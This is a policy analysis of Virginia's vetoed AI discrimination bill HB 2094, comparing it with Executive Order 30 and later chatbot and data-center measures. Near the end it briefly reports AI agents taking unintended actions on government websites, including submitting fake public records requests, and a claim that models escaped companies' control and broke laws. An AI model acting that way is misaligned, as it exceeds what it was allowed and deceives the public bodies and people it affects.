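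The final bill required no outside audits. Maldonado later told the law firm Fisher Phillips that she had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on provisions that seemed too onerous, including some on audits. She also said there weren't enough people with the skills to audit AI. The bill did not exempt small businesses, although the attorney general had to consider a company's size when deciding whether to give it time to fix a violation. Youngkin complained in his veto message of the burden on smaller firms.

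Maldonado gave her reasons for the bill in a Pluribus News *Q&A* during the 2025 campaign to pass it. She said hiring software had removed women and people of color from the lists of candidates that employers saw, and that AI had caused unintended harm in housing lotteries. She compared the checks she wanted to the quality assurance that technology companies already do. If a program's results included nobody from a particular group, she said, the company should find out why, though there might be a good explanation.

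When the interviewer asked why existing discrimination law was not enough, Maldonado said Virginia needed both that law and her bill, and that waiting to correct social media's harms had shown the danger of acting late. She thought AI was "too new" for a product liability approach. She said the bill would not stifle innovation, since it only required companies to check their systems first. She also said states were acting because Congress had not.

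Maldonado described the bill as "focusing first on developers", which doesn't fit the final text well, because deployers would have had to run the risk programs, complete the impact assessments and answer to consumers. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, thought it might put too much of the work on deployers.

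### The objection that the bill was too weak

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, and the Consumer Federation of America said they supported the bill's goal but asked senators to vote against it unless it had major changes. Their joint letter, *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), called for a direct ban on discriminatory AI, protection for workers, fewer exemptions and a right for consumers to sue.

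Their most serious complaint concerned the high-risk test. Consumer Reports said a vendor could market its program as "assisting" human decisions, or a landlord could decide that the score was not its principal basis for choosing tenants. Either would then treat the bill as inapplicable and disclose nothing, leaving the rejected applicant and the attorney general little reason to suspect a violation. Consumer Reports cited research from Cornell University that found very little compliance with a New York City law on automated hiring tools and attributed this partly to wording similar to the bill's.

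The bill's safeguards would have done little about this. The attorney general could have demanded documents only with reasonable cause to believe that someone had violated the law. Companies would have had to prove that they qualified for the exemptions in one section of the bill, but the high-risk test was in the definitions section, so the attorney general would probably have had to prove that a system met it.

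Some of EPIC's other criticisms were overstated. In *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), EPIC said the bill exempted health care providers as an industry, but the exemption for most providers covered only certain uses of AI. A hospital that let software refuse treatment with no clinician involved could still have had duties under the bill. EPIC also said the bill restricted people's rights to sue over discrimination, but the bill left existing rights unchanged, though it created no new right to sue.

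Maldonado does not appear to have answered EPIC point by point. She came closest when she told Pluribus News that "Nobody is 100% happy with this bill". She acknowledged that people would call it too friendly to industry because it gave individuals no right to sue, but said she had worked hard to include other things that civil society groups wanted. She told a Senate committee on February 12, 2025, that every group that had approached her had gotten some of what it wanted but not all.

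This explains how she reached a compromise, but it does not address the concern that companies could decide for themselves that the bill didn't apply to them. She did say she was open to further changes. Her concessions won some business support. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the state's broadband association backed the amended bill.

### Narrower bills after the veto

Maldonado said in a November 14, 2025, interview for Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025) that she would bring back a version of HB 2094 limited to health care, which would still include some form of impact assessment. She planned about a dozen technology bills for 2026. She remained cautious about private lawsuits, though she thought they might be appropriate where chatbots harmed minors. The next month she told Dogwood that she would not reintroduce HB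 2094, which is consistent with her earlier plan if she meant the full bill.

It is unclear whether she ever filed the health care version. Her bill on AI in mental health care, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 668* (2026), addressed a different problem. It would have let therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary support and prohibited AI from providing therapy without a therapist. The bill died in the 2026 session, according to VPAP's *HB668* (2026). Another of her proposals, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 669* (2026), dealt with chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

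Maldonado's main chatbot bill was HB 635, the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), part of a set of meeting papers, summarizes it. The bill would have let companies offer companion chatbots in Virginia only if the chatbots were incapable of certain harmful actions. Companies would also have had to remind users regularly that they were not talking to a human, and have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

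Legislators postponed HB 635 to 2027, along with most of the session's other AI bills that they did not reject. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs both JCOTS and the House technology committee, set three conditions for AI bills, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). The bills could not conflict with the state's privacy law, cost the state much money or conflict with an executive order that President Trump issued in late 2025. That order threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Virginia was due to receive nearly $1.5 billion of that money.

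Maldonado had expected HB 635 to be safe because Trump's order allowed states to protect children. She became less confident after the White House warned Utah about a bill that also concerned child safety. In February 2026, she said the House was being practical about the risk to Virginia and that she hoped to make progress in the near future. Hayes also objected that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound.

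JCOTS spent 2026 studying some of the unresolved questions. It planned to expand its earlier work on chatbots to cover companion chatbots and children. Legislators also told it to report by November 1 on whether independent organizations could check AI systems against safety standards. Such organizations might eventually provide the auditors that Maldonado had said were missing.

By October, lawmakers sounded more ready to act. They approved priorities for regulating chatbots, with a focus on child safety, parental controls and mental health (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*). Hayes, who had urged patience in February, said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, 2026, *Delegate*). Dickens found that several legislators from Southwest Virginia also expected action in the 2027 session. HB 635 closely fits the chatbot priorities. By early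 December, there was no clear public sign that Maldonado would try again to pass a general law on AI discrimination.

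## Did the executive order answer the case for the bill?

Executive Order 30 set rules for the state's own AI, so it did not do what Maldonado wanted from HB 2094, which dealt with AI that companies use. Youngkin's case for the veto therefore rested on his other arguments, which were that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would be too rigid, too hard on small firms and bad for growth. His point about small firms was the strongest, but he could have dealt with it by proposing an amendment.

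### The veto message and the task force's principles

In his *Governor's Veto* (2025), Governor Youngkin wrote that he supported responsible governance of AI and that his order had established it "across the Executive Branch". He also cited the expert task force working with his administration. He did not claim that the order protected people from private companies' AI, or that executive action was a better way to regulate companies than a statute. He seems to have mentioned the order mainly to show that he took the subject seriously.

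His administration sometimes described the order more loosely. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force* calls it a "balanced approach to AI use in the Commonwealth", which could suggest that it covered everyone in the state.

The task force came closer to the bill's subject than the rest of the order did. Youngkin announced it in October 2024, with ten volunteers to advise policymakers, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM AI Task Force Agenda* (2024) for a December meeting listed "Ensuring a Favorable Regulatory Climate" and a separate discussion of guardrails. So the administration was discussing how to regulate AI businesses before HB 2094 reached the governor, but the task force could only give advice.

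The Virginia AI Task Force delivered its final report almost ten months after the veto. The report can't show what Youngkin was thinking in March 2025, but it explains his administration's approach much more fully than the one-page veto message. Its main principle was that Virginia should speed up innovation instead of "constraining it with added regulations and restrictions". The task force wrote that legislators should ask what gap exists in current law before passing a new one, and should intervene only when other approaches are "demonstrably insufficient", and then only to fill the gap.

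The task force thought companies already had commercial reasons to make AI safe and trustworthy, because investors and customers value those qualities. It also favored voluntary standards from private organizations, research by universities, and disclosure. It acknowledged that children might need more protection.

Youngkin did not reject all AI legislation. He accepted another of Maldonado's 2025 bills, HB 2124, which dealt with synthetic content.

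### The same program in a state agency and an apartment building

Suppose a firm sells the same scoring program to two customers. A state agency uses it to decide who gets help with rent, and a property management company in Richmond uses it to choose tenants. The program automatically rejects people with low scores, so the management company's use meets HB 2094's test for a high-risk system.

The table compares the rules for the two uses as of July 1, 2026. The bill's duties would have begun that day, and VITA had issued its revised policy the day before.

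| | State agency, under Executive Order 30 and VITA's rules | Management company, under HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test the program? | Agency staff must check for unlawful discrimination before approval and audit regularly for bias | Nobody expressly; the developer must document its evaluation and the company must complete an impact assessment |
| Who is told? | Every applicant, before the agency uses AI to decide | Applicants with whom the program interacts; some rejected applicants also get reasons |
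| Who can appeal? | Depends on the law governing the benefit; the order creates no new right | Rejected applicants, if the program used personal data they had not supplied themselves |
| Who enforces the rules? | The agency's own leaders, VITA and the Secretary of Administration | The attorney general |
| What is the penalty? | No fine; the secretary can refuse approval, and the governor can dismiss most department heads | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if willful |

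HB 2094 did not apply to public bodies, so it would have changed nothing for the person seeking help with rent. The order did nothing for the person seeking an apartment, so after the veto only existing laws protected her.

On paper, the agency's rules are stricter than the bill in some ways. They ban black-box AI and require extra human oversight for benefits data. The bill had neither requirement, and it would have let the management company's program reject people with no human involved until an appeal.

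The bill had stronger enforcement. The attorney general, who would have enforced it, is independent of any landlord, while the order relies on the executive branch to police itself. JLARC found that some agencies had left AI uses out of the registry. But a landlord could also have kept a program hidden by deciding that the bill didn't apply.

### The order's effect on state contractors

The order could still have affected the apartment building through the firm that made the program. To sell to the state agency, the firm must provide a way to switch the program off and a log of how it reaches decisions. Maintaining two versions costs money, so the firm might sell the same version to the management company.

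But the management company would not have to read the log or tell applicants that the program exists. VITA's contract rules on deleting data and not using it to train commercial products only protect people whose information the state holds, so they don't cover the landlord's applicants. A developer with no state contracts could ignore all of these rules.

The task force suggested using the state's buying power more ambitiously. Private organizations would set voluntary standards and certify companies that met them, and Virginia could adopt those standards for companies seeking state contracts. Developers might also advertise their certification to landlords. The arrangement could improve the products on the market without a new law, but a landlord could still buy a cheaper program from an uncertified firm.

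HB 2094 also relied on voluntary standards, through a presumption in favor of companies that followed them. The task force wanted a law only if the standards failed, whereas Maldonado wanted a legal duty that companies could meet by following the standards.

### Whether existing law was enough

Youngkin wrote that many laws already gave companies responsibilities on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. This was partly true for the apartment applicant. A landlord who rejects people because of their race breaks the law whether a person or a program makes the choice. HB 2094 defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* unequal treatment or effect, so it relied heavily on existing law to determine what counted as discrimination.

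Tenants also have a federal protection that weakens the case for the bill. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a tenant-screening company's report must tell the applicant and name the company. The applicant can then dispute errors in the report.

The bill would have added duties that applied before anyone was harmed, such as the impact assessment. These duties matter most where discrimination is hard to see. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the program scored everyone else, so she may have no reason to suspect that it treats a group unfairly.

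The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, had asked Youngkin for a veto on February 19, the day the Senate passed the bill. The Chamber agreed with the goal of ethical AI but wanted the state to rely on existing laws first and add risk-based rules only where those laws fell short. It complained that the General Assembly had not analyzed whether Virginia law already covered the harms the bill addressed, and that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act.

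The request for an analysis was reasonable because JCOTS's recommendation to legislators was only a paragraph long. But the Chamber gave no example of a conflict with the Human Rights Act, and the bill expressly preserved people's rights under other laws.

The administration's advisory task force later supported one of the bill's main ideas. It wrote that citizens "should be made aware of whether and how AI was used" in decisions that affect them, and it called disclosure one of the most effective regulatory approaches. VITA's rules require this disclosure from the state agency, but Executive Order 30 does not require it from the management company, and the federal notice does not have to explain what part AI played.

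This looks like a gap in existing law by the task force's own test. Market pressure is unlikely to close it, because the developer's customer is the landlord, not the applicant. A landlord may be happy with a program that wrongly rejects some good tenants, as long as the apartments fill. The task force's principles would therefore support a short law requiring disclosure, though probably not the risk programs and impact assessments in HB 2094.

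### Whether a statute would have been too rigid

Youngkin argued that HB 2094's "rigid framework" did not account for how fast AI was changing. An executive order is easier to update. VITA could require earlier notice in June 2026 without a vote in either house. To make the same change to HB 2094, Maldonado would have needed to get a new bill through both houses.

But officials don't always act that quickly, as the late police standards show. An agency can also loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them, and people outside government may hardly notice.

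HB 2094 was also more flexible than Youngkin suggested. Its duties depended much more on the kind of decision a company was making than on the technology. If the management company had replaced its scoring program with a newer model that read bank statements and wrote a verdict on each applicant, the bill could still have applied. The presumption in companies' favor referred to the latest version of the NIST framework, so that part would not have needed an amendment each time NIST updated the framework.

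The bill's list of exempt technologies was more likely to go out of date. As companies used chatbots more to choose tenants or employees, they might have claimed the chatbot exemption for systems that legislators had never pictured. This supports Youngkin's argument, although he was worried about excessive burdens, and here the rigid wording would have made the bill too weak.

### The cost to small firms and to growth

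Youngkin said the bill would be especially hard on small firms and startups "that lack large legal compliance departments". The Chamber pointed out that HB 2094 had no explicit relief for small businesses, unlike Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act. Under the bill, a couple renting out three apartments would have had to produce the same kinds of documents as a company renting out 3,000 if both let an AI program choose their tenants. The couple could have used the AI developer's paperwork for much of the assessment, but they would still have had to understand the law and keep records for years.

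Some of the Chamber's figures made the burden look broader than it was. The Chamber reported that 98% of small businesses use some kind of AI-enabled tool, but the bill wouldn't have covered most of those tools. For example, it didn't apply to a bakery that used AI to write advertisements or filter spam. The Chamber also cited a survey in which almost three-quarters of small businesses said that limiting access to AI would harm their growth, but the survey measured opinion about limits in general.

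Even so, the objection had substance, and Youngkin could have tried to address it by returning the bill with an amendment that exempted small deployers or shortened their assessments. An exemption would have left people rejected by small landlords without the bill's protections, though they need homes just as much as those rejected by large ones. Youngkin may have thought the bill had too many other faults to be worth amending.

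The evidence about growth was weaker. Youngkin said his administration had helped launch 10,000 startups and added thousands of technology jobs, and he warned that the bill would undermine this progress. But those gains came before the bill could have had any effect, and he did not estimate how many jobs or how much investment the state would lose. The task force later said that early regulation had harmed innovation and investment in Europe, but it gave no figures.

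Some law firms cited the veto message for an estimate that compliance would cost nearly $30 million, but the message contains no such figure. The estimate would be hard to interpret anyway without knowing how many companies would share the cost and whether they would pay it once or every year.

The growth argument could still be right, since the bill might have led companies to avoid Virginia or stop using AI in the decisions it covered. But nobody has shown how large either effect would have been, and the executive order has little bearing on that argument because it governs state agencies.

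### What each measure could survive

A new governor acting alone can cancel Executive Order 30, but VITA's rules have a separate basis in statute. Watson (2026), the state's chief information officer, told legislators in *Briefing to The Joint Commission on Technology and Science* that setting technology policy and standards was one of VITA's four main roles under statute. The rules for the rent assistance program could therefore outlast the order, though a governor could press for weaker ones.

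HB 2094 would have been harder to undo than the executive order, but fairly easy to leave unenforced. An attorney general who disliked the law could have declined to bring cases. A rejected tenant could not have sued under it, so she would have had little way to insist on reasons or an appeal.

### What Governor Spanberger could order

Youngkin did not want to impose new duties on AI companies, so his order shows little about what a more determined governor could have done. His successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed an order on AI and data centers on September 18, 2026. Hers is a better test because she was much more critical of the industry.

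In *Executive Order 22* (2026), Virginia Governor Spanberger wrote that AI companies were "foisting" risks on Virginians. She accused them of building AI into products in ways people cannot avoid and of using sensitive data without permission. She also wrote that models had escaped companies' control, broken laws and damaged other businesses. She wrote that companies "must engage in development that prioritizes people and safety".

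She could not turn that last demand into a legal duty. She relied mainly on Article V of the constitution, as Youngkin had, and on statutes about the governor's powers. Her order created a rapid-response AI Task Force and a policy planning unit to support it. It put three of her own officials in charge: the Chief Transformation Officer, the Counsel to the Governor and the Secretary of Administration, according to a passage quoted by the blogger lowkell (2026) in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*. *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force* (Gatz, 2026) reported that the task force is to develop policy and legislative proposals on job losses, data privacy and cybersecurity.

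Her plans for data centers faced the same limit. She wanted to prohibit the secrecy agreements that developers sign with local governments, and to make data centers pay for the infrastructure they need. Gatz found that Spanberger could carry out some of the plan herself but needed the General Assembly to act on other parts in 2027. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026) described the plan as a package of legislative proposals. She could at once direct an office in her administration to publish a toolkit within 120 days, with model questions for local governments to ask developers.

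A month later Spanberger used her authority again, this time on cybersecurity. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had disclosed that some of its AI agents took unintended actions on government websites. These included submitting fake public records requests on a Virginia Department of Education site, according to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026). Spanberger said she understood that the agents had not accessed sensitive information.

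She responded with Executive Directive 6, in which she told the public safety secretary to write a statewide plan for preventing and handling cyberattacks. She also ordered state officials to hold regular briefings with leading AI companies, researchers and regulators. The briefings may be a useful way to get information, and they show that a governor can do more about private AI than write rules for agencies. But the directive could not make a company change how it trains or tests its models, and it probably could not make one attend a briefing.

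Spanberger also wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress a few days after signing Executive Order 22. *In New Letter, VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Act* (2026), by the blogger lowkell, reproduces a press release in which she said states were acting "within their more limited areas of jurisdiction". She wanted federal rules because the potential effects of AI were too great to leave to private companies. In remarks quoted in *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026), she compared AI to the defense, space and airline industries, which governments have long regulated, and called Congress's inaction "absolute negligence".

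Spanberger faced two limits. As governor, she needed a statute to put general duties on companies, and even a statute could not create the nationwide framework she also wanted. Only the first limit would have prevented rules for the Richmond landlord. HB 2094 would have covered that landlord without any help from Congress, and Spanberger's task force could propose a law that does the same, though the General Assembly would have to pass it.
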